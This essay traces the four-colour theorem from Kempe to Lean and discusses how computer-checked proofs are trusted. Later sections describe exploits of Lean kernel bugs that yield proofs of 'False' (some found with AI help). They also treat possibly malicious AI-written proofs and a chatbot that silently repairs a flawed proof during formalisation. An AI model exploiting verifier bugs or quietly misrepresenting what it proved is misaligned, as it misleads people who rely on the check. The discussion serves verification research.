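Kempe supposed that some maps need five colours and considered one with as few countries as possible, so that four colours are enough for every smaller map. He could assume that exactly three countries meet at each meeting point. Let the map have F countries (counting the outside as one), E borders and V meeting points. Each border has two ends and three borders end at each point, so 3V = 2E. Euler's formula says that F − E + V = 2, and multiplying it by 6 and replacing 6V with 4E gives

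6F − 2E = 12.

We give each country with k borders the number 6 − k. Since every border belongs to two countries, these numbers add up to 6F − 2E, which is 12. At least one of the numbers must be positive, so some country has five borders or fewer. Countries with two, three, four and five borders therefore form an *unavoidable set*, meaning that every such map contains at least one of them.

Kempe then tried to show that each of the four is *reducible*, meaning that it can't occur in a smallest map that needs five colours. If a country has three borders, one can remove it, colour the smaller map with four colours and put the country back. Its neighbours use at most three colours, which leaves one for it. The same argument works for two borders.

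A country with four borders may have neighbours coloured red, blue, green and yellow, in that order. Kempe looked at all the red and green countries that connect to the red neighbour through other red and green countries. If this chain doesn't reach the green neighbour, swapping red and green throughout the chain turns the red neighbour green, so red becomes available. If it does reach the green neighbour, it cuts off the blue neighbour from the yellow one, so swapping blue and yellow in the chain that starts at the blue neighbour frees blue.

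For a country with five borders, Kempe sometimes needed two swaps. Each works on its own, but the first can change the chain that the second relies on. Percy Heawood found this mistake in 1890 and used what remained of the argument to prove that five colours are always enough. Kempe's proof was short and every step was open to inspection, so people can wrongly accept even a surveyable proof. But because the proof was surveyable, Heawood could find the mistake by reading it, and others could see that he was right.

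### What the computer checked

Kempe's plan can still work with a different unavoidable set. In 1904 Paul Wernicke replaced the single five-bordered country, or *pentagon*, with two pairs: two adjacent pentagons, and a pentagon next to a hexagon. Heinrich Heesch later developed a method called *discharging*, which gives a neat proof that every map contains one of these pairs or a country with fewer than five borders.

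Suppose that some map contains none of them, and give each country with k borders a charge of 6 − k. The total charge is 12, and only the pentagons have positive charge, one unit each. Let every pentagon give a fifth of a unit to each of its five neighbours, all of which must have at least seven borders. The pentagons now have no charge. A country with seven borders started at −1, so it would need at least six pentagons around it to become positive, but then two of those pentagons would be adjacent. Countries with more borders started too low to become positive. No country has positive charge, yet the total is still 12, which is impossible.

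Nobody managed to show that Wernicke's pairs are reducible, so mathematicians looked for larger groups of countries, called *configurations*. In 1913 George Birkhoff found that a diamond of four pentagons is reducible. There are 31 ways to colour the ring of six countries around it, not counting renamings of the colours. In 16 of them one can colour the diamond immediately, and in the other 15 after suitable swaps, whatever the rest of the map looks like. The number of colourings grows quickly with the size of the ring, reaching 199,291 for a ring of 14 countries.

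Appel and Haken used a computer to test whether configurations were reducible. In the basic version of the test, the program lists the colourings of the ring and marks those that extend to the countries inside. It then marks every colouring that swaps can always turn into a marked one, and repeats this until it finds no more. If every colouring is marked, the configuration is reducible. Appel and Haken estimated that checking the output for one of the harder configurations by hand would take a person about five years of 40-hour weeks.

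Appel and Haken constructed the unavoidable set by hand, using 487 rules for moving charge and going through about 10,000 neighbourhoods. The published set had 1,482 configurations. Before the announcement, Appel's daughter Laurel read 700 pages of working and found about 800 mistakes. Most were typing errors, and she corrected all but fifty herself. Haken took comfort from how quickly they repaired the rest, since they could easily replace a configuration that failed. The quick repairs are some evidence that the proof was robust, but hardly an independent check.

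### Three later proofs

In 1994 Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to check Appel and Haken's proof and gave up after a week. They worried mainly about the part done by hand, which was very complicated and which, as far as they knew, nobody had independently checked in full. They wrote their own proof on the same plan, with 633 configurations and 32 rules, and published it in 1997. They used a computer for both parts, and trusted the result more because people had done less of the checking.

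Georges Gonthier, a computer scientist, was still not satisfied. He points out in *Formal Proof* that rerunning the code would only repeat any mistake by the programmer. In 2000 he and his colleagues used a proof assistant called Coq to write a formal proof that part of the 1997 code was correct. But they might have misstated what the code was supposed to do, in which case the four-colour theorem might not follow. So they formalised the proof of the whole theorem, finishing in 2005.

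To verify the four-colour theorem, Gonthier proved once that whenever his checking program returns "true", the configuration is reducible, so Coq didn't need a written-out proof for each configuration. Coq then ran the program on each of the 633 configurations, with as many as 20 million cases for a single one. A reader still has to confirm that the formal statement is the four-colour theorem, but can do this without knowing anything about the configurations.

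In September 2026 Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* reported a proof with 8,202 configurations, designed to make colouring maps faster. The earlier proofs guarantee one reducible configuration in a map, so a program has to find one, remove it and search again, which takes about n² steps for n countries. The new proof guarantees a number of reducible configurations proportional to n that don't touch each other, so a program can remove many at once. Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues (2026), in *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations*, found these configurations partly in "flat" regions, where the charge is zero after discharging. This reduces the number of steps to about n log n, which for a million countries is roughly 20 million instead of a trillion, ignoring constant factors. In October a sequel, *Four-Coloring Planar Graphs in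 Linear Time* (2026), removed the log n factor.

Inoue and colleagues expect readers to check the argument that certain computations are enough, check that the C++ code carries them out, and then run it. Nobody needs to look at the configurations. There are more than 2¹⁰⁰ neighbourhoods to consider, so the code sorts them into groups, and a machine with 256 cores completes all the checks in a couple of hours. The new result has no formal proof. Producing one would require a proof assistant with an accepted formal account of C++, and the computation is much larger than Gonthier's.

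A programming mistake could therefore have gone unnoticed, but it would do limited damage. Gonthier's formal proof already shows that four colours are enough, so only the stronger claim and the speed depend on the new code. If the program returned a wrong colouring, anyone could find the error by checking each border.

### Is running a program an experiment?

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem meant changing the concept of proof. *Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017) reconstructs his argument, which starts from three features traditionally expected of a proof: it convinces, it is surveyable, and it can be written out formally. Appel and Haken's proof is not surveyable, because nobody could go through the calculations in a lifetime. To accept it, one has to believe that the computer worked properly,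 which people learn from experience. Tymoczko concluded that running the program was an experiment, and that the four-colour theorem was therefore the first theorem mathematicians knew only *a posteriori*, with the help of experience and not by reasoning alone.

Secco and Pereira object that Tymoczko sometimes uses "survey" to mean taking in a proof as a whole and sometimes to mean checking it step by step. The difference matters for the four-colour theorem because a person can understand why an unavoidable set of reducible configurations is enough to prove the theorem, and how the test for reducibility works, without being able to carry out the test 1,482 times. Tymoczko therefore exaggerated when he said that no mathematician had seen a proof of the theorem, since mathematicians had seen the whole plan of the proof, though not most of its steps.

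Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. A good mathematician's proof is still a proof in the ordinary sense if it is too hard for me to follow, and so is one that a computer produces by ordinary methods. Teller seems right that what a proof is doesn't depend on who can follow it. But his reply is about whether the problem is solved. Tymoczko was also asking how anyone knows that it is, and checking matters to that question.

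Also in 1980, Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker accepted that the proof rests partly on experience, but argued that this was not new, since ordinary calculation does too. When Cole multiplied his two factors of 2⁶⁷ − 1 on the blackboard, someone following him had to trust that she had read the digits and done the arithmetic correctly. Her confidence came partly from having done a lot of arithmetic that turned out right. If this makes her knowledge empirical, then mathematics was partly empirical long before computers.

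This is a good argument against the claim that the four-colour theorem was the first of its kind. But it extends Tymoczko's conclusion to hand calculation instead of refuting it, so it doesn't show that anyone knows the theorem by reasoning alone. It also leaves out the practical difference that anyone in Cole's audience could have redone the multiplication with a pencil, while someone who doubts the reducibility of 1,482 configurations needs a computer.

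Tymoczko also inferred, less convincingly, that mathematics had become less certain. Dag Prawitz agreed with him that people know the four-colour theorem only a posteriori, but pointed out that a computer's report can be more trustworthy than a person's. The history supports Prawitz. Kempe's mistake was in reasoning that people had read, and Robertson and his colleagues were more worried about Appel and Haken's hand-checking than about their programs. Some mathematicians still wanted to distinguish computer-assisted results from other theorems. Swart (1980), who had been working on the problem himself, proposed a new category between conjecture and theorem, although he thought it reasonable to regard all mathematical truths as a priori.

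### Relying on memory, people and machines

The philosopher Tyler Burge rejected the assumption, which Tymoczko shares with Detlefsen and Luker, that relying on a fallible source makes knowledge empirical. Suppose a mathematician in the middle of a long proof uses a lemma she remembers proving yesterday, without first testing her memory. Her memory might be wrong, but her reason for believing the lemma is yesterday's proof, not a theory about how good her memory is. If relying on memory were enough to make knowledge empirical, hardly anyone would know a theorem with a long proof by reasoning alone.

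Burge distinguishes *justification*, for which a person can give reasons, from *entitlement*, which she can have without being able to give reasons. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Cognition through Understanding*, most of the arguments in a volume of his essays rest on this distinction. He thinks that people are entitled to rely on their memories, and on what others tell them, unless they have a reason for doubt. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* notes that he later extended this account to computer-aided proofs. In his view, Appel and Haken's computer did their reasoning for them, so they could know the theorem a priori from its output, much as a student can know a theorem a priori from a lecturer's word.

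Burge's account fits Appel and Haken well, since they knew what the program was doing at each stage, but it fits less well when nobody understands how a machine reaches its answer. A neural network that merely labelled a configuration "reducible" would not be carrying out anybody's reasoning, even if it were nearly always right. But philosophers who follow Burge have pointed out that such a system can also supply a proof, which an ordinary program can check by steps that people understand. The proof assistant Lean checked AlphaProof's proofs of three problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad in this way.

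Someone can be entitled to believe a result without being ready to announce it. In September 1971 Yoshio Shimamoto, who ran the computer centre at Brookhaven National Laboratory, showed that the four-colour theorem would follow if one particular configuration passed the basic test for reducibility. Heesch was visiting that day and recognised it from his own list of configurations that had passed. On Burge's account, Shimamoto was presumably entitled to take Heesch's word, but he asked for a new check anyway. After 26 hours the computer found that the configuration did not pass. By then rumours of a solution had spread widely. Burge explains how one can know a theorem through other people and machines, but not how much checking to do when so much depends on one answer.

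### Reading, doubting and reuse

Another answer is that the mathematical community checks a proof over time. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that a proof is "only one step in the direction of confidence". A mathematician explains her proof to colleagues, and if they find it plausible, she writes it up and circulates it. Referees read it, and then a wider audience. Readers restate the result in their own terms, generalise it, find other proofs and use it in their own work. If the result leads to no contradictions and connects with other results, people come to regard it as established.

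On this view, surveyability matters because people can't do any of this with a proof they can't read. De Millo and colleagues concluded that formal proofs about computer programs would never inspire confidence, since nobody wants to read them or talk about them. (The computer scientist Leslie Lamport replied that year in a *Letter to the Editor*; he thought the paper made excellent observations but drew wrong conclusions about verifying programs.)

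Even motivated experts can fail to find an error by reading a proof. An American and a Japanese group of topologists announced contradictory results about the same object, so at least one of the proofs was wrong. The groups exchanged proofs, and although each had every reason to find a mistake in the other's, neither could. Then a third group obtained the American result by another proof, and the Japanese group went back to reconsider. The third proof was evidence for the American result, but it didn't locate the error.

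De Millo and colleagues also take Kempe's case to show that other mathematicians, not formal logic, correct mathematicians' errors. Heawood did find Kempe's error, but it took eleven years, even though the problem was famous. They also cite an estimate that mathematicians publish 200,000 theorems a year, most of which are ignored, so the process they describe can support confidence only in the small fraction that people read and use.

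Trust within a community doesn't always come from reading the proof, either. Lipton, one of the three, wrote in *the four color theorem* (2009) that he tended to believe Appel and Haken's proof but had no first-hand knowledge of it. He knew Appel's son, who had helped with the programming, and he admired Haken for insisting that earlier mathematicians had done four-fifths of the work. "Someone like that deserves to be right," he wrote. This is a social process, but Haken's modesty is weak evidence that the proof handles its 1,482 configurations correctly.

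Gonthier's formal proof is a better test of their prediction. Hardly anyone will read its 60,000 or so lines, but Wilson thought that with it even the doubters could consider the problem solved. Social confidence still has a part in this. Gonthier says that people can establish empirically that a proof checker works, because it runs on many different inputs. So the doubting and reuse that used to apply to each proof now apply largely to the checker, and every theorem it accepts benefits. (Proof checkers have had errors in their kernels too.)

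### Referees who could not finish

The *Kepler conjecture* says that no arrangement of equal balls fills a larger share of space than the usual pyramid of oranges, which fills about 74 per cent. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, completed with help from his student Samuel Ferguson. The proof consisted of about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to a panel of twelve referees, who worked on it for several years. They reported that they were 99 per cent certain it was correct, but could not certify all of it and had run out of energy. The journal published the main part in 2005.

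The process De Millo and colleagues described had broken down at an early stage, but not because the theorem was obscure or the referees were careless. The referees had found no serious mistake, but they couldn't complete the check. It isn't clear how a reader should have used their figure of 99%. It was a judgement about how the work had gone so far, and nobody could calculate it as one can calculate a probability for a Miller–Rabin test.

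Hales responded by starting a project to write a formal proof, which he expected to take about 20 work-years. He and 21 co-authors completed it in 2014. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists both the Kepler conjecture and the four-colour theorem among formalised results.

The formal proof still required human reading. Software could check the steps only after someone had written them out, so Hales reorganised the whole argument and published it as a book for the team to work from. People probably read the proof more closely to formalise it than the referees had to judge it. But once the software had accepted a part, nobody had to reread it, so many people could share the work over eleven years without relying on anyone's stamina.

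### A published proof that most mathematicians reject

The Kepler referees were nearly convinced, but most experts remain unconvinced by Shinichi Mochizuki's proof of the *abc conjecture*, even though it has passed peer review. The conjecture concerns whole numbers with a + b = c and no common factor. If d is the product of the distinct primes that divide a, b or c, the conjecture says that c is rarely much larger than d. More exactly, for any exponent greater than 1, only finitely many cases have c greater than d raised to that exponent. For 5 + 27 = 32, the primes are 2, 3 and 5, so d is 30, which is less than c. But c is not greater than d raised to the exponent 1.1, because 30^1.1 is about 42.

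Mochizuki posted his proof in 2012, in four papers totaling about 500 pages that rely on inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT), which he had developed largely alone. Few people could follow it. O'Neil (2012), in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved*, argued that a proof is a social construct, so Mochizuki had no proof until he had convinced other mathematicians, which was his job. O'Neil reasonably puts the burden on the author, but if convincing other mathematicians were enough, Kempe would have had a proof until 1890. O'Neil's criterion works better for deciding when the community should declare a problem solved than for defining what a proof is.

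Aaronson avoids this difficulty in *Death of proof greatly exaggerated*. He says that when mathematicians call a theorem "proved", they mean roughly that they agree all the ideas are in place for a formal proof that a machine could check. This consensus can be mistaken, as it was about Kempe's argument, because whether the ideas are in place doesn't depend on whether mathematicians agree that they are.

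In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week in Kyoto discussing the proof with Mochizuki. They concluded that the proof of one statement, Corollary 3.12, had a serious gap. Mochizuki answered that they had misunderstood the theory. In 2021 his own institute's journal published the papers. He was the journal's chief editor but took no part in the refereeing. According to Peter Woit's blog post *ABC is Still a Conjecture*, by then only a small group based in Kyoto and Nottingham still believed the proof, and other mathematicians had moved on.

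De Millo and colleagues' account fits this outcome well. Mathematicians outside the group don't use the theory, so it gains no support from reuse, and publication has made little difference. But an outsider can't use the account to determine who is right. If Mochizuki's proof were correct but too unfamiliar for others to learn, mathematicians would reject it in the same way. Scholze and Stix's objection is better evidence against the proof than the general lack of interest, because it identifies a step that someone can examine.

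A formal proof could settle the matter without requiring everyone to learn the theory, and Mochizuki has begun one in Lean. *On the Formalization of IUT* (Mochizuki 2026), a progress report from April, divides the work into five stages. The first is the disputed step, deriving Corollary 3.12 from the theorem before it, and the second is to prove that theorem from the earlier papers. At the time of the report, the project was in what he called the early "skeletal" part of the first stage, and the code was not ready for release. Mochizuki regards the logic as simple and describes verification as a welcome but secondary aim. He mainly wants a precise record that other mathematicians can't misinterpret.

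Outsiders have more reason to care about verification. Even a finished first stage would show only that the corollary follows from the theorem as he had written it in Lean. Critics could still ask whether the formal definitions match those in the papers and whether the theorem is true. Until the code is public, nobody outside the project can check even the first stage.

The abc conjecture may be settled without this. On 7 December 2026, Levent Alpöge announced that he and a colleague, working "heavily heavily" with Claude, had proved it and several other famous conjectures (Raw Story, *The world will never be the same*, 2026). 鹭羽 (2026), in *Claude一口气连破8大世纪猜想，横扫数论界*, adds that the result includes an explicit bound on c. A correct proof by another route would establish the conjecture but leave open whether Corollary 3.12 follows from the theorem before it.

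## What does a computer-checked proof leave unchecked?

A proof assistant such as Lean checks whether a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to decide whether that statement is the one they had in mind. Even if Lean accepts every step of Mochizuki's argument, his critics will have to read his definitions to find out what he has proved.

### How a proof assistant works

Programmers give each piece of data a *type*, such as "number" or "text", so that a computer can catch errors such as adding a number to a name. Lean extends this to mathematics. Each statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. Take the lemma that every multiple of 4 is even. Its proof works like a function that takes a number and a proof that the number is a multiple of 4, and returns a proof that the number is even. Given 12 and a proof that 12 is a multiple of 4, it returns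 a proof that 12 is even. If someone supplies 6 and a proof that 6 is a multiple of 3, the types don't match and the kernel rejects the step. A long proof combines many such functions, and the kernel checks that the types match each time one is used.

Hardly anyone writes out these functions in full. Mathematicians use *tactics*, which are programs that search for the next few steps, and an AI model can write the whole proof. Neither has to be reliable, because the kernel checks whatever they produce. An author can type "sorry" in place of a step that isn't finished, and Lean will give a warning and continue.

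The kernel also accepts *axioms*, which are statements assumed without proof. Most mathematics in Lean uses only three. Roughly, they are that equivalent statements are equal, that one can choose an element from anything non-empty, and that one can treat related objects as equal, like 1 and 13 on a 12-hour clock. But authors can add any other axiom, including the theorem they are supposed to prove, so a careful reader has Lean list the axioms a theorem depends on before trusting it.

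Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, posed four questions about computer-checked proofs in *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, a November 2026 post on the Xena blog. Does the formal statement match the intended one? Does the code compile? Does it prove that statement? Is the proof valid? He thinks these questions matter most when AI has written the code.

### Does the formal statement match the intended one?

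Buzzard gives a two-line Lean file that seems to state Fermat's Last Theorem. It defines the claim that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3,

aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

A Lean file that states Fermat's Last Theorem for all natural numbers a, b and c compiles, but the statement is false. The theorem is about positive whole numbers, and Lean's natural numbers include 0. If a = b = c = 0 and n = 3, both sides of aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ are 0, so the equation has a solution that the statement says doesn't exist.

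Anyone trying to prove this version would discover the mistake, since a false statement has no valid proof. But if the theorem were still an open conjecture, a program trying to settle it could return those four numbers as a disproof, and Lean would accept it.

Mistakes that make a statement too weak are harder to notice, because the computer still accepts the proof. DeDeo and Duede (2026), in *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof*, mention an early attempt to formalise quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about pairs of odd primes, in the proof assistant Isabelle. No number met the attempt's definition of "prime", so the formal theorem was true only because it applied to no numbers.

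Even the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which took Hales and his colleagues eleven years, involved a slip of this kind. According to *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026), a reader pointed out in 2017 that Hales had bounded the density of a packing inside a ball of radius r by π/√18 + c/r, where c could depend on the packing. The intended statement had a single c for all packings. The traditional conjecture follows from either version, because c/r approaches zero for any one packing as r grows. But the kernel would also have accepted the proof if the difference had mattered.

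A reader also has to know what a statement's terms mean to judge whether it is right, and for some theorems that takes a lot of reading. Mathlib, Lean's main library, contains more than 100,000 definitions that experts have checked, but it still lacks many parts of mathematics. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, needs over 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib, not including any proof.

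The classification of finite simple groups has the same difficulty. A group is a collection of transformations that can be combined and undone, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Simple groups are the ones that don't break down into smaller groups. The theorem is that every finite simple group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, the *sporadic groups*. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which runs to about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a formal proof of 43.1 million lines, which dozens of AI agents wrote in 24 days, directed by the company's staff. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that during this work they found a problem in one of the published arguments and took another route.

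The kernel checks the proofs, so nobody has to read 43.1 million lines to trust the result. But the statement depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the sporadic groups, most of which are not in Mathlib. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom managed to prove it.

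The existence of a proof is good evidence against some mistakes in the definitions. If the definition meant for one sporadic group described a different group, the real one would be missing from the list of finite simple groups, so the theorem would be false and have no proof. But if the definition of one of the infinite families were so broad that it let in groups from outside the family, the theorem would become easier to prove. So a proof is some reason to think that the list is complete, but not that it contains no extra groups.

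Sometimes the formal statement isn't meant to be the main theorem. In October 2026 the AI company OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and by Buzzard's count about 45% came with Lean code. Of 290 results with Lean code, he found about 38 in which the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. (His two counts don't quite agree, since 290 is nearer 40% of 722.) One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw the paper and the code side by side might wrongly assume that Lean had checked the main theorem.

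### Does the code compile, and does it prove that statement?

On 4 September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced the first complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Its model Claude had written 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, following a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's proof from the 1990s. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the proof, his own machine ran out of memory compiling the code. He told the company that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled there. Anyone can repeat this check in principle, but they would need a similar machine.

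A successful compile is also easy to misread. A project can compile without errors if Lean never opens the file with the main theorem, so the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* tells authors to confirm that the build includes that file. Lean's editor normally shows blue check marks beside a finished theorem. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, Ilunga (2026) got them to appear beside a nonsensical proof a few lines long by exploiting a bug in how Lean splits strings of text, not in the kernel.

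Once the code compiles, the reader still has to confirm that its theorem is the one she has read. Lean lets authors introduce their own notation, so one line among 13 million could look exactly like Mathlib's statement of Fermat's Last Theorem and mean something else. To check this, the reader writes the statement in a short separate file, using only definitions she trusts, and a tool called comparator compares it with the theorem in the author's code. According to Reservoir, Lean's package index, a successful run guarantees that the two statements are the same, that the proof uses only the axioms the reader allowed, and that the kernel accepts the proof. Anthropic used a comparator to match its theorem to Mathlib's, and the Lean and Mathlib communities did the same for the Riemann hypothesis.

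The guarantee holds only if the kernel is correct and the author's code doesn't escape the sealed environment in which the tool runs it. Both are reasonable concerns when a stranger or an AI model has written the code. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends comparator for any proof that might be malicious, a term it applies to all unreviewed AI-written proofs.

### Who checks the checker?

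On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with the help of AI. Lean's kernel accepted it only because of an error in the kernel. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False", the statement from which every other statement follows, and the developers had a correction ready within an hour. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, explained the error in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). The kernel replaced a certain kind of definition with a simpler one and dropped some parts of the original before checking them, so a meaningless expression in those parts could go unnoticed.

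This was unlikely to happen by accident, because Lean's front end catches the bad expression in ordinary code. Someone would have to write a program that passes the definition straight to the kernel. But the exploit also worked against comparator, as the release note *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledges.

Kumar's proof had also passed a version of nanoda, one of the independent checkers meant to catch such errors, that was about a week old. That version had a different error, which nanoda's developers had just corrected. The proof exploited both errors by using an expression that Lean's kernel never checked and the old nanoda accepted.

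Lawrence Paulson, a computer scientist who has worked on proof assistants for decades, was sceptical of independent checkers in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026). He knew of no case in which one had caught an error that got past a kernel, and he compared them to a spare car that you tow everywhere and that also breaks down.

Paulson wrote this on 30 July, and cases turned up almost at once. By 1 August Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI system to find several more errors in the kernel, and de Moura reported that nanoda caught all of them. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes three further ways to prove "False" that Selsam found later. Nanoda caught the proofs that exploited one of them but accepted those that exploited another. The third was in Lean's *runtime*, the supporting software that manages memory while Lean runs. It required at least 18 gigabytes of free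 memory and had no effect on kernels that don't use the runtime.

Independent kernels catch errors, but they are less independent than they seem. If each of two kernels missed one bad proof in a hundred, and their errors were unrelated, both would miss only one in ten thousand. This calculation fails if one programmer copied part of the other's design, as happened with lean4lean, a third checker that shared the July error. It also fails if someone is looking for a proof that will pass both kernels. Breitner hadn't yet seen an AI agent try to exploit an error in Lean without being told to, so for now that risk is mainly a reason to use up-to-date checkers on proofs from people one doesn't trust.

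The verified checker con-leche rules out programming mistakes in the kernel, provided its own proof of correctness is sound. According to de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), that proof shows that any definitions and theorems con-leche accepts can be interpreted in set theory so that the theorems are true. "False" isn't true under any interpretation, so con-leche can't accept a proof of it unless set theory contains a contradiction. The correctness proof therefore also addresses doubts about whether the rules of Lean's logic are consistent, which a second kernel that follows the same rules can't do.

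The compiler that turns con-leche into a working program could still have errors, and so could the runtime. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust. He then proved that the new version, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm, which helps rule out mistakes in the translation. A proof that passes both checkers could be wrong only if similar errors affected two unrelated compilers or runtimes, which is very unlikely.

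Another worry, though not a serious one, is circularity. Claude wrote con-leche's consistency proof under Breitner's supervision, and the proof was checked by Lean's official kernel, whose errors had made con-leche necessary. For a flawed proof to pass, it would have to exploit an error in that kernel, presumably by accident, and people can check the proof with the other kernels too.

The assumption about set theory can't be removed in the same way. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency, so any proof that Lean is consistent must assume something Lean can't prove. Hales notes that translating a type theory like Lean's into set theory takes the usual axioms plus the existence of some very large infinite sets. Mathematicians who already accept those sets take on no new risk with this assumption.

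### Can a formal check settle what a statement means?

Con-leche's guarantee is itself a formal theorem, and somebody has to read it to check that it means what de Moura says. Kallel and El Louadi argue that nobody can hand this check to a computer. They take their argument from James Fetzer, who made it in 1988 about computer programs and physical machines.

Suppose someone wants a program to confirm that Buzzard's two-line file expresses Fermat's claim. The program can compare the file only with another formal statement, so she writes one, this time with a, b and c positive. The program reports that the two differ. At least one of them must be wrong, but to know which, she has to judge for herself what Fermat meant. Adding more formal statements would raise the same question, so the process ends when a person decides that one of them expresses the intended claim.

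The argument seems correct, but it establishes less than it appears to. It also applies to English, since someone who paraphrases Fermat's claim has to judge whether the paraphrase is faithful. A judgement can be very reliable without a proof behind it. Anyone who knows Lean can read a correct one-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem and see that it is right, but could easily miss a mistake in 5,600 lines about groups. How much to worry depends on how much there is to read, how well people have tested it, and who can read it.

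DeDeo and Duede argue that a formal proof can be used to verify an ordinary one only if it adequately represents the theorem and tracks the steps of the ordinary proof. To support the claim that a representation is adequate, mathematicians mostly test its definitions. Someone could test a definition of "prime" by proving in Lean that 2 and 3 are prime and 4 is not, a test that the faulty definition behind the reciprocity theorem would have failed at once. DeDeo and Duede point out that such tests give inductive support, as experiments do, so they can make people confident in a formal statement but can't prove that it is the right one.

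A wrong definition can also pass a sensible test. For example, counting a finite group's elements can't always confirm that the group is defined correctly, because two of the infinite families in the classification, the orthogonal and symplectic groups, include different groups of the same size. Höhn (2026), in *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean*, tells these groups apart by counting classes of elements that are their own inverses.

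Höhn's work could also provide a stronger check. He has constructed 15 of the 26 sporadic groups in Lean, with proofs of their sizes and simplicity. If someone proved that his groups are the same as Axiom's, any mistake in those 15 definitions would have to be in both versions. Fetzer's argument would still apply, because Höhn's definitions are formal too, but the proof would rule out nearly all careless slips and leave mainly misunderstandings that both sides share. Agreement would be weaker evidence if the same AI model had written both versions. The other 11 sporadic groups, including the largest, the Monster, would still need separate checks.

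Kallel and El Louadi are more concerned about who will do the reading. They measured the files for ten results that OpenAI released with Lean proofs in August 2026. The proofs take up 379 times as much space as the statements, so the part people need to read is small. But the statements rely on 218 definitions from OpenAI's own files, and the project's records list the review as "agent-reviewed", meaning that AI did it.

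One of the ten is a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, which is about when one can recover a group from a certain algebra built from it. Within a day a critique appeared, arguing that the groups in the counterexample lack a property the conjecture requires. A mathematician at OpenAI rebutted it, and others suspected that AI had written the critique. The dispute continued four weeks later, and as far as Kallel and El Louadi could find, no specialist had read the 223-line statement and publicly given a verdict.

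If the file defines the required property in the standard way, as they say it does, then the kernel has already checked that the groups in question have it. So they can't be quite right that the dispute is over whether the proof's lemmas about that property apply to those groups. A critic would have to find a fault in the kernel or in one of the file's 22 definitions. They do identify one definition that an expert should look at. Lean sorts its objects into levels, and this definition, which should cover all Hilbert spaces (a kind of infinite-dimensional space), covers only those on the same level as the group.

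Kallel and El Louadi argue that laboratories can produce more formally proved results than specialists have time to check, a shortage they call *adjudication scarcity*. Suppose a laboratory has a million dollars and each result costs $2,000, roughly the upper limit of what OpenAI reported. The laboratory can produce 500 results. If a specialist needs 20 hours to check that a statement means what it should, and the specialists in that field can spare 400 hours a year between them, they can check only 20 results a year. Kallel and El Louadi contrast this with an OpenAI counterexample from May, of which five mathematicians published a readable, checked version on the day of the announcement. Those five had presumably seen it beforehand, so the contrast may mostly show that it helps to recruit readers in advance. Using Mathlib's definitions wherever they exist would also help, because experts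 don't need to recheck them for each new theorem.

### Does the formal proof match the written one?

Even when the formal statement is right, the accompanying proof in ordinary language may be wrong. DeDeo and Duede illustrate the need for tracking with a faulty proof that there is no largest prime. In this proof, the product of all the numbers up to N, plus 1, is supposedly prime because no number from 2 to N divides it. But for N = 5 the result is 121, which is 11 × 11. Lean has a correct proof of the theorem, but that does not make this one valid.

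An AI model that translates a proof into Lean can repair such a mistake without anyone noticing. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave a chatbot a bad proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where the expression is 1. The chatbot instead used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid Lean proof. A test that checks only whether Lean accepts the result would count this as a success.

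Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in a major result. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can become infinite in a finite time when a suitable force acts on the fluid. It published a paper and a Lean proof. One lemma in the paper bounds a function using four derivatives of another, while the closest result in the Lean code is weaker because it needs five. The main theorem evidently doesn't depend on the difference, since the kernel accepted a proof with the weaker bound. But a mathematician who wants to use the paper's version must rely on the paper's argument for it. Bastounis and colleagues say that Lean hasn't checked this argument, but they don't claim that it is wrong.

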